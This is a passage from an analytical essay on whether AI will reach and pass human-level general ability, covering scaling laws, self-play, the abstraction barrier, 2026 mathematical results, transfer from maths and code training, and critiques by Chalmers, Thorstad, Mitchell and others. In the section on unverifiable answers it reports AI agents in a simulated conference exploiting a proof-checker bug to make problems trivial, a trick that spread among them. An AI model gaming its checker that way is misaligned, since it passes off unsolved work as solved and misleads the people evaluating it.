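*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, complains that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The complaint is fair, because a ten-year-old has general intelligence, but most people who talk about AGI mean a machine that can do an adult's work. Someone could accept everything the *Nature* comment says about what models can do and still deny that those models are AGI in that sense.

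One way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart is to ask each side to predict how a model will perform on a new task. If their predictions match, they disagree only about words. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, like Morris and colleagues, thought that the models of 2023 were broad but often unreliable, so the two groups disagreed mostly about how good a system has to be to count as AGI. Disputes over whether AGI needs a body or must be able to make revolutionary discoveries are also mostly about words. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would keep consciousness out of the definition, because nobody knows how to test for it and the answer wouldn't change how well a system performs.

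Other disagreements are about facts. Marcus expects Astra to do much worse on messy real-world tasks than on tests with checkable answers, and employers can find out whether he is right. Researchers can test whether a scratchpad is a good substitute for continual learning, and whether models still give confident answers when the evidence is thin. The sceptics have the better evidence on these questions so far, mainly because GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra both fell short when Epoch AI tested them on its own staff's work.

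## Whether human ability is a ceiling for machines

The latest models still fall short of people at ordinary office work, so it may seem early to ask whether machines will stop at human level. But people already disagree about it, and those who expect human ability to matter as a limit may have quite different things in mind. The main possibilities are:

- Machines can never exceed the most capable people.
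- Machines will get stuck near the level of the most capable people for some years, until somebody finds a new method.
- Human ability is an arbitrary point on the way up, and machines will pass it without slowing down.

The chess programs that followed Deep Blue play better than any person, so machines can exceed human ability in at least some tasks. Human ability could be a permanent limit only for systems as general as a person, and for work such as science that depends on new ideas.

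Many things could slow AI down, including a shortage of chips, electricity or money, but it would be a coincidence if one of these ran out just as machines matched the most capable people. A reason to expect progress to stop at that level in particular has to involve people. The better arguments are based on the fact that people write the text models learn from, invent the concepts in it and judge the results.

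### Learning from human examples

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that people wrote, so pretraining rewards matching people, including their mistakes. If 60 out of 100 writers get a date wrong, the model that predicts them best will also get it wrong 60% of the time. A model that always gave the right date would score worse.

A model can do somewhat better than the people it learns from. Suppose that in a chess position, 40 out of 100 players find the best move and the other 60 divide evenly among six bad ones. A model that copies the players will find the best move 40% of the time. If its developers make it always pick the most common move, it will find the best one every time. This method fails when most people make the same mistake, and it can't produce a move that none of the players would have considered.

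AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess, shogi and go, got round the problem by playing against itself. Roughly, it works like this:

1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A search tries those moves several turns ahead and finds better ones than the network would have picked alone.
3. Training adjusts the network so that it suggests the better moves straight away.
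4. The improved network guides the next search.

The rules of the game determine who won, so no step depends on how well people play.

Reinforcement learning does something similar for language models when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the stages after pretraining have started to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. The argument from imitation therefore applies to a shrinking share of a model's training. Checking the answers matters because repeatedly training a model on its own unfiltered output can make it worse.

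### The abstraction barrier

A model might go beyond imitating people and still be limited to ideas that people have already had. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier, and credit the hypothesis to Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind, one of their co-authors. Current models are very good at absorbing and recombining human concepts. If they can't form new ones, they may surpass people only in speed and memory.

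Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose a modern model were trained on as much text as today's models get, but the text contained only scientific knowledge from before Newton. The model would not learn about calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism from it. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

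They are probably right, but a person who only read the same books would fail too. Physicists needed centuries of observations and experiments as well as ideas. The thought experiment is therefore good evidence that reading isn't enough, but only weak evidence about a machine that can use a telescope or run a laboratory. Genewein and colleagues partly accept this, suggesting that systems might overcome the barrier by forming concepts from raw sensor data and testing them against the world.

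Lerchner (2026) also has a philosophical reason for expecting a barrier. He argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that computation isn't a physical process in its own right. For example, a chip's voltages vary continuously, and they count as 0s and 1s only because someone has decided which voltages stand for which. He concludes that computation always depends on a "mapmaker", an agent with experiences who divides the physical world into meaningful symbols.

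But Lerchner's paper, as *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) emphasises, is about whether machines can be conscious, which is a different question from what they can do. He distinguishes between simulating experience and having it. Unlike a simulated fire, which doesn't burn anything, a simulated calculation still gives the right answer. Scientists could use a concept that improved their predictions even if the machine that produced it had no experiences.

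Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist whom Genewein and colleagues cite, has a more practical reason for doubt. People take in and give out information far more slowly than their brains can process it. They have to compress what they know to communicate it, which forces them to form deep abstractions. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data may never need to form them. Training on human writing seems to give models many human abstractions anyway, but it's unclear whether they also learn to form their own.

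### Answers that nobody can check

Reinforcement learning needs a reward signal, and people can't reliably grade work they don't understand. If graders sometimes prefer a convincing wrong answer to a correct one they can't follow, training may make the model more convincing but no more accurate. Genewein and colleagues call the broader difficulty the evaluation problem. Nobody knows how to give fast, detailed feedback on *general* ability once machines are better than the people grading them, and without that feedback progress might stall or even reverse.

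However, human judgement doesn't put the limit exactly at human ability, because judging is often easier than doing. Many readers who could never write a great novel can recognise one. A model that learned from their preferences could in principle write better than any living novelist, and would stop improving only when readers could no longer tell its better writing from its worse.

Developers can replace human graders with automatic ones, but a model may learn to exploit flaws in the automatic graders. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one. The trick quickly spread to other agents, which used it on problems they hadn't solved. Some agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert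 the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to punish the cheats.

Chess programs can solve this more easily by playing each other. The results give every program a rating, however far above human level it is. AI systems could also set problems for one another. But chess results measure only skill at chess, and nobody has designed a contest that measures general ability. Researchers could instead judge systems by an open-ended goal such as scientific progress, but the feedback would be slow and sparse.

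Part of that delay comes from physical experiments, which can take years however fast a machine thinks. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than particle physics or drug development. Slow experiments limit how quickly machines can improve, but they don't cap machines at human level, because human scientists have to wait for the same experiments. A machine that chose its experiments better than people do would still make faster progress.

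### Google DeepMind's assumption of no ceiling

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) bases Google DeepMind's safety plans partly on the assumption that AI won't stop improving when it matches the most capable people. The paper supports this assumption with three claims.

One is that AI has already outperformed everyone at several tasks. The best chess program had an Elo rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. On the Elo scale, a player who is D points stronger has an expected score of

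1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With a difference of 761 points, this comes to 98.8%. Shah and colleagues also mention go, shogi, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and predicting the shapes of proteins.

They also claim that AI systems are becoming more general, as the move from Deep Blue to language models shows. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, ranked in the 89th percentile on a set of competitive programming questions and was more accurate than people with PhDs on a test of graduate-level science.

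Finally, they say they have looked for a principled reason why progress should stop at the level of the most capable people, and haven't found one. They admit this evidence is "somewhat anecdotal".

These claims left a gap at the time, because the superhuman programs were narrow and, as Shah and colleagues acknowledged, the general ones were mostly well below human experts. Their unsuccessful search is also weaker evidence now, because *From AGI to ASI*, which shares several authors with their paper, treats the abstraction barrier and the evaluation problem as open questions.

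AlphaFold may be the best example for those who argue that human ability is not a ceiling for machines. They point out that it has an intuitive grasp of proteins far beyond any person's, and that many superhuman programs use methods very different from human ones. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that people had measured, but nobody had described to it the patterns it uses. So machines can evidently find some patterns in data that people haven't put into words.

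### Advantages of digital systems

A machine with roughly human reasoning would still differ from a person in ways that matter more as computers improve. Genewein and colleagues list six:

| Advantage | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Input and output | A language model can take in several books in seconds |
| Thinking speed | Faster chips, or more of them, let it get through more reasoning in the same time |
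| Memory | It can memorise large parts of the internet and keep far more in mind than a person can |
| Moving between computers | Its owner can transfer it to a better machine |
| Copying | Its owner can duplicate it along with everything it has learned |
| Shared experience | Copies can pass what they learn directly to one another |

Even if individual systems got stuck at human level, a very large group of them might exceed it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI systems the world can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because running each system gets about ten times more efficient and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5 times. At that rate, a thousand artificial researchers would become 625,000 in two years.

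A large group doesn't always outperform a more able individual. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who analysed and voted on moves that four world-class players had suggested. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same mistakes, and Genewein and colleagues say it's an open question how much a group of similar models gains from working together.

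Biology gives another reason to doubt that people are near a natural limit, since it would be surprising if evolution had produced the best possible learner. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that brains can't use some efficient techniques that computers can. For example, an image-recognition program can reuse the same learned connections on every part of a picture, but each part of the brain's visual system has its own. They also suggest that people see far too little data to make the best use of their brains. If the rule for balancing network size and training data in AI also applied to brains, a person would ideally learn from about 10,000 times more data than they encounter in a lifetime. This estimate is speculative, because nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains.

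### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Chalmers offered a more general argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction isn't extendible, because parents can't adjust it to get a cleverer child. Copying a brain into a computer might not be either, if the people who did it didn't understand how the brain worked. His argument then goes:

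1. If people build human-level AI, they will use an extendible method.
2. If they use an extendible method, they will be able to extend it soon afterwards.
3. Extending it will produce an AI that exceeds human level.

It follows that human-level AI will soon lead to something better, unless a disaster, a deliberate halt or some other obstacle prevents it.

Chalmers's argument assumes that the method doesn't stop working at human level. Developers got from GPT-2, whose output barely made sense, to GPT-4 largely by using more data and computing power, so the method was extendible over that range. But if the method had depended entirely on imitating people, the improvements might have run out near human ability. Self-play and automatic checking fit the argument much better, since they can keep producing improvements after a system has nothing left to learn from people.

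Chalmers then argues that machines above human level would design still better machines, until some were as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. This argument requires each increase in intelligence to bring a proportional increase in the ability to design the next system. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, then after 25 generations the machines will be about 11 times as capable as the first (1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8). But if the improvement halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain will never exceed about 21%.

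David Thorstad, another philosopher, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that returns are likely to diminish. Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, and one slow step can hold up all the others. Resources are limited, and enormous increases in computing power have often produced only modest improvements in performance. He also thinks Chalmers gives too little evidence that gains in intelligence bring proportional gains in design ability.

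The history of computer chips supports Thorstad. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They reply that AI could change this, because a developer can add artificial researchers much faster than a university can train human ones. They estimate that a little over a year of growth in hardware and efficiency would let a developer run 18 times as many at the same cost. But more researchers wouldn't make the experiments any faster.

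Thorstad's objections are good reasons to doubt a runaway increase in intelligence, but much weaker reasons to expect a ceiling at human level, because diminishing returns can set in long after machines have passed that level. Even in the example where each improvement is half the size of the previous one, the machines end up 21% more capable than the first.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

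If human ability were a ceiling, you would expect progress to slow down as machines approached the best people. The research group AI Impacts collected data on this in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and its companion pages on go, image classification, and draughts and StarCraft:

| Task | To reach the bottom of the human range | To cross the human range | Further progress, up to 2020 |
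|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | About 49 years | About 11 years |
| Go | 0 to 19 years | Over 30 years | 3 years |
| English draughts | – | Over 30 years | – |
| StarCraft (a video game) | – | About 20 years, to high professional level | – |
| Classifying photographs | Over 14 years | 3 years, from an untrained to a trained person | 5 years |

Chess ratings allow a rough comparison of how fast programs improved below and above the best human level. Human ratings range from about 800 for a beginner to Carlsen's record of 2882, so programs gained about 42 points a year over the 49 years they took to cross that range. Counting back from 2020 puts the start of reliably superhuman play at about 2009. By 2024 the best program was 761 points above Carlsen's record, a gain of about 50 points a year since 2009. Computer and human ratings come from different pools of players, so they aren't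 strictly comparable, but they show no slowdown near the top of the human range.

The top of the human range can also rise. AI Impacts thinks the human chess record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because the best players learn from them.

These figures also show that machines can be slow to pass a point even if it is arbitrary. They took decades to get from beginner to champion level in most of the games. Language models have been much faster on some tests. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the best models did little better than guessing on difficult science questions in early 2023, but by 2025 they outscored people with PhDs.

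The data have a serious flaw as evidence against a ceiling, though. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* quotes the prompt from AI Impacts that inspired this kind of study, which asks about "intellectual skills where machines have surpassed humans". A list of such skills can't include any at which machines stalled before surpassing humans. Most of the tasks are also games, with clear winners and no need for slow experiments, so they leave out the obstacles most likely to cause a stall.

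### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is a better test of the abstraction barrier, because it requires new ideas but avoids most of the other obstacles. A proof needs no physical experiments, and a program such as Lean can check it if it is written in the program's formal language. If models still couldn't get beyond existing mathematics, a lack of new concepts would be a likely explanation.

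The first major result was compatible with the barrier. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine (2026) called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and reported that human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. The model used existing ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model hadn't invented anything "fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

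The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to explain this way. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which you colour each item, and each rule links two items so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is extremely hard to tell a puzzle in which you can satisfy nearly all the rules from one in which you can satisfy hardly any. If he is right, it is also extremely hard to improve even slightly on the standard methods for many practical optimisation problems.

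Experts had worked on the Unique Games conjecture for decades. When rumours of an AI proof spread in September, three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). OpenAI's proof was one of 372 results released on 6 October. It came with a version checked in Lean.

Proofs in this area often use a code, which writes each possible answer as a long string so that a checker can detect cheating by reading only a few symbols. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent much of her career on the conjecture, found that OpenAI's proof used neither the long code nor the short code, which researchers already had. She wrote to her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive construction, and she also called it "alien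 craziness" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). She still suspects that a proof using a more natural code may exist.

Other results in the release were surprising too. One is a faster way to multiply large grids of numbers, using an approach that Aaronson says is completely different from earlier ones. Another solves a problem about quantum computers that he and a colleague posed in 2007. The answer was the opposite of what most experts expected, so a model that only repeated the expert consensus would have got it wrong.

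Someone who believes in the abstraction barrier can reply that the new code is an example of a concept people already had. People also supplied the conjecture, the idea of using codes in such proofs and the reasons for caring about the answer. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing way of thinking, and creating a new one, as in quantum theory and Cubism. They note that AI's achievements so far, including its proofs, can mostly be placed in the first two groups.

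This reply defends the barrier only by making it much weaker. The long code was also an addition to an existing field, and nobody would say that the people who developed it couldn't form new concepts. If inventing an unfamiliar mathematical object counts as recombination, then so does most of what human mathematicians do. The remaining claim is that machines can't create an entirely new way of thinking, or discover something like the concept of force from raw observations. The mathematical results don't test this, because they all started from questions people had already put into words. But a machine without this kind of creativity could still surpass nearly all scientists.

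### Fields without a proof checker

Mathematics is a good test of the abstraction barrier because it has few of the other obstacles. For the same reason, success in mathematics is much weaker evidence of what machines can do in medicine, management or literature.

The Unique Games paper shows a hint of the problem. Lean could check whether the proof was correct, but not whether anyone could follow it. Moshkovitz found the paper "so horribly written" that she couldn't read it without help from AI. Many of the citations were irrelevant, and the claims she needed to understand one part of the proof were so scattered that she had to ask GPT-6 Astra to piece together what it established. The paper did better than any expert had on the quality a program could check, but it did poorly on readability, which only readers could judge. This was one expert's reaction on the first evening, and OpenAI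 may not have tried very hard to make the paper readable. Still, you would expect this pattern if automatic checking had driven most of the progress.

People also have to confirm that the statement Lean checks is the one they meant, and decide whether the result matters. Some results listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) have no Lean version, so mathematicians will have to check those proofs themselves. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

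Other fields fall between mathematics and literature. Programmers can test software quickly, but the tests may miss a security flaw or an awkward design. A clinical trial can show whether a drug works, but it takes years. A company can see whether its strategy made money, but it can rarely tell how a different one would have done. All of these fields eventually provide some feedback that doesn't depend on human opinion, so machines could exceed the best people in them, but perhaps much more slowly than in mathematics.

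A long stall seems most plausible where human judgement is the only test, as in philosophy or some questions of public policy. Even there, a model might improve if habits it learned from mathematics and code, such as looking for mistakes and trying a different approach, also helped with other work.

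## Whether progress on narrow tasks adds up to general ability

Whether habits from mathematics help with other work is part of a bigger question, because nearly everything developers train a model to do is narrower than the ability they want. Narrow work could lead to a general system in three quite different ways:

- A single narrow objective could be so demanding that a system has to become broadly capable to do well at it. Predicting text is the main candidate.
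- Developers could train many narrow skills into one model, until the skills help each other or together cover nearly everything people do.
- Developers could connect many specialist systems, so that the whole is general even though no part of it is.

Deep Blue used none of these, so its failure to lead to anything more general is weak evidence about today's models.

### One objective that needs many skills

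Predicting the next word well takes reasoning as well as knowledge of the subject. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective novel whose last page names the murderer. A reader who has followed the clues can predict the name better than one who hasn't. A model trained only to predict the next word also does better if it can add up a bill or guess how an angry customer will reply. Winning at chess is a single objective too, but hardly any knowledge from outside the game helps with it.

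Training a model to predict text also reinforces shortcuts. A model could do fairly well on detective novels just by learning that the first suspect is rarely guilty. Training pushes it to follow the clues only once shortcuts stop reducing its errors.

Those errors fall in a regular way as developers use bigger networks and more text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this scaling law:

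L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- L is the average prediction error. For each token (a word or part of one), the error is the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
- N is the number of parameters in the network, and D is the number of tokens it trains on.
- E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict writing perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69.
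- A, B, α and β are constants that they fitted to the data: 406.4, 410.7, 0.34 and 0.28.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, L is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, L is 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. This increase in scale requires roughly 100 times as much computation for training and halves the avoidable part of the error. The typical probability the model assigns to the right token rises from about 14% to about 16%.

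*From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year through better chips (1.5 times a year), more spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take around two years. The law's constants are less certain. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law in 2024, they got about 1.82 for E, which leaves much less avoidable error.

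### Why lower error doesn't determine which abilities appear

The scaling law predicts an average over all kinds of text, and a large gain in an important ability can barely change that average. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on arithmetic with several steps, and a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1% to giving it 90%. The model has gone from useless at this arithmetic to fairly good at it, but L falls by only ln(90) / 10,000, or about 0.00045. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower L by the same amount.

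Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly. Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which small models scored close to chance and larger ones did much better. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of these jumps. A model that gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80% of the time gets the whole answer right about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), but at 95% per digit, that rises to about 60%.

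This makes abilities easier to forecast once somebody has chosen a task and a smooth way to score it, but it doesn't provide a list of the abilities the next model will have. *From AGI to ASI* adds that scaling laws have predicted benchmark results very well over a limited range, but that simple scaling laws sometimes break down.

### Pretraining as an approximation to universal prediction

There is also a theoretical reason to expect training on prediction to produce general ability. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that favours the simplest explanations of its data, and AIXI uses it to predict the results of its actions. A network with limited capacity can't memorise all the text it sees, so pretraining pushes it to find patterns that explain a lot of text at once. The argument is that, with varied enough data, the network should come to resemble Solomonoff's predictor.

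Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tested this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) by training networks to predict the output of randomly generated programs. Larger networks did better, and some of what they learned carried over to other prediction problems.

A program that predicts data well can also store it in less space, so compression can be used to test real language models. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, which DeepMind had trained mainly on text, to compress pieces of photographs and recordings of speech. It shrank the images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the standard image format PNG, and the speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures exclude the size of Chinchilla itself, which is far larger than the files, so it isn't a practical way to compress them.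 But the results are good evidence that a text model learns methods of prediction that also work on other kinds of data.

The argument supports some generality, though probably not as much as its defenders want. Human writing is a very unusual sample of all computable data. A predictor with a low average error can also make large errors in complicated situations, as Suwandi showed for imperfect copies of AIXI's predictor.

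### Whether training in mathematics and code helps elsewhere

If reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming also improves other abilities, training on a few well-chosen subjects might be enough to produce general ability. Otherwise, developers will have to train each ability separately.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 reasoning models and found that most that did well in mathematics had not carried the improvement over to other areas. To find out why, they trained two versions of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics questions. One version learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, while the other attempted the questions itself and got a reward for correct answers.

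Both versions became much better at mathematics, but the one trained by imitation got worse at other tasks. Its score on a coding test fell from 29.7% to 21.9%, and its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. The version trained with rewards rose to 40.6% on coding and stayed at about 70% on instructions. Its internal activity and choice of words also stayed much closer to the original model's, which may be why it kept more of its other abilities.

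Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tasks by the relative gain in mathematics. For tasks that need little reasoning, the version trained with rewards scores 29%. That figure overstates the transfer, because most of it comes from one question-answering test where the original model's low score of 10% inflated the relative gain. Without that test, the figure would be about 5%.

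*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, had more discouraging results. It used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Scores rose by 2.87% on average in the areas the models had trained in and fell by 3.19% elsewhere. One coding model gained 30% on coding and lost 23% elsewhere.

These models differed in many ways besides their training subjects, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each, one in mathematics, one in code, and one in subjects that depend more on knowledge. Training on mathematics helped with code, and training on code helped with mathematics, but neither reliably helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-based subjects helped with both mathematics and code.

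Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, found a similar asymmetry. They trained copies of a model with four billion parameters on 5,000 prompts each, and varied both the subject of the prompts and the source of the reward. For some copies, a program checked the final answer. For others, the reward came from a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

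| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Graduate-level science | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, with an answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Half mathematics and half chat, with predicted preferences | 78.6 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 54.0 |
| Chat, with predicted preferences | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics greatly improved coding, even though the prompts included almost no programming. It didn't change the science score, and it improved conversation only about half as much as training on chat did. More surprisingly, training on chat, with no correct answers to learn from, improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did.

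The model probably already had most of the ability to solve competition problems from pretraining, and almost any sensible reinforcement learning got it to use that ability. A few thousand conversations are unlikely to have taught it that much. Consistent with this, Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gains in mathematics and code. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion. In its experiments, performance on mathematics, code and science improved when the model trained on other areas, probably because it already knew a lot about those subjects. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and tables improved mainly when the model trained on them directly.

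If this is right, many of these experiments show reinforcement learning bringing out general ability that models had already gained from predicting text. This is useful, but it isn't the same as narrow skills adding up to general ability. Training may also add some new ability. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models that practised some types of problem got better at related types, by 6.3% in arithmetic and 11.7% in algebra, though one type of algebra problem is not very different from another.

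The studies' findings also conflict. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made coding worse. Training on code generally improved performance in other areas when the starting model could already follow instructions. A raw pretrained model seemed to pick up the rigid format of the code data, and then answered other questions in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

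Developers can get more transfer by choosing their training tasks carefully. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much each of six subjects helps the others and favours those that help most. It raised the average score across 14 benchmarks by 1.6 to 2.8 points over other ways of choosing. Training on one kind of task also doesn't always seem to weaken a model's other abilities. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), a model trained on practical applications kept its scores on tests of code editing, long documents and mathematics, and several of its other abilities improved.

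All of these experiments used small models, and the largest companies train on many more kinds of task, so transfer may work better in their models. But on this evidence, skill in mathematics and code mostly helps with similar work. Companies can still broaden their models' abilities by adding one field after another, as long as someone can supply a reward for each.

### Joining specialists together

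Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks that general ability doesn't have to be in a single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he describes "Comprehensive AI Services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stop. He expects it to become general roughly like this:

1. AI research consists of tasks, such as proposing a design, writing code and running tests.
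2. Developers automate more and more of these tasks.
3. Eventually they have a service whose task is to develop new services.
4. People can then get a service for almost anything, even though no part of the collection has general intelligence or long-term goals of its own.

An economy is general in this sense. It can produce both aircraft and cheese, though probably no company makes both.

Someone still has to work out what the customer wants, divide up the job, and notice when the pieces don't fit together. If people do this, they become the bottleneck. If a machine does it for every kind of job, that machine has much of the general ability that the services were supposed to make unnecessary. Gwern Branwen made a related argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He expected systems that choose their own actions to beat passive tools in the market, partly because choosing what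 to do and what to look at helps them learn.

As Drexler predicted, companies tend to hand AI one task at a time. Epoch AI, for example, now partly automates basic chart-making. Hong and colleagues dropped that task from their tests of Epoch's office work because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

But Fable 5.1 isn't a chart-making specialist, and today's agent teams aren't much like Drexler's collection either, since they usually consist of many copies of a general model with different instructions and tools. About 10,000 agents spent 88 hours on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). *From AGI to ASI* also mentions teams that hold tournaments between hypotheses to find new uses for existing drugs, and treats large groups of agents as one possible path from AGI to superintelligence.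 That reverses Drexler's order, because general ability comes first and the team multiplies it.

Truly specialized systems remain in use mostly as tools. A language model can call a chess program or AlphaFold and get a superhuman answer, but it still has to determine when to call them and check whether the answer makes sense.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, thought that researchers kept mistaking an early success for the start of a continuous path to their goal. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he repeats his brother Stuart's comparison of this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing does bring the monkey closer to the moon, and taller trees would bring it closer, but it could never get there by climbing trees.

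Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. The first is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. People described Deep Blue and later programs as steps towards general AI, but each time further progress ran into the same obstacle, a lack of common sense. A system can improve at chess or speech recognition without acquiring any of the everyday knowledge people use to handle unfamiliar situations.

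Mitchell's objection is a good reason not to extrapolate from a benchmark to AGI, but it doesn't show that any particular approach can't lead there. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted only 12 seconds, and it was still a step towards the airliner. Probably the best way to tell whether an approach is leading to general ability is to see whether the same method keeps working as the tasks get less alike. Deep Blue's method could not have produced a poem, whereas language models write poems, repair software and learn unfamiliar games, so the objection is weaker against them than against the programs Mitchell started from. It still applies to some extent when a company trains separately for each new benchmark.

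Many researchers shared her doubts, at least until recently. In a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The answers are hard to interpret now because companies have not only scaled up what they had in early 2025 but also done much more reinforcement learning and given models better tools and memory. A respondent could have been right that scaling wasn't enough and still be surprised by what followed.

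### A proof that human-like intelligence is too hard to learn

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They say they have proved that nobody can create human-like intelligence by learning from data in a feasible amount of time. The proof works roughly like this:

1. Imagine an engineer who can collect perfect examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer may use any learning method.
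2. The engineer must find a program, no longer than some limit, that behaves as a person might. It doesn't have to be right every time. It only has to beat random behaviour by more than a negligible margin.
3. Any feasible method for doing this would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem you get examples of inputs and outputs, and you have to tell whether some small circuit predicts the outputs perfectly or every small circuit does hardly better than guessing.
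4. Computer scientists have already proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is at least as hard as a huge class of problems that almost all experts consider infeasible. So the engineer's task must be infeasible too.

Van Rooij and colleagues point out that real engineers have worse data and less freedom than this hypothetical one, so real projects should be even harder. They conclude that AI systems may imitate some human behaviour but will fall far short of actual human behaviour.

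Michael Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) identifies a gap in the argument. The proof assumes, without justification, that the examples could follow any pattern at all, including patterns made to be as hard as possible to learn. Human behaviour follows one particular pattern, or a family of them, and nobody has shown that it is among the hard ones. Guerzhoy argues that to repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and allow for each system learning some patterns more easily than others.

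The criticism seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The same reasoning, applied to chess players' moves, would show that no program could learn to predict them better than chance, but programs do so easily. The mistake resembles LeCun's use of the no-free-lunch theorem, since both draw conclusions about the problems people actually have from a result about all possible problems. Learning human-like intelligence could still be infeasible, but that would depend on facts about human behaviour that the proof leaves out.

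### Why the profile is jagged

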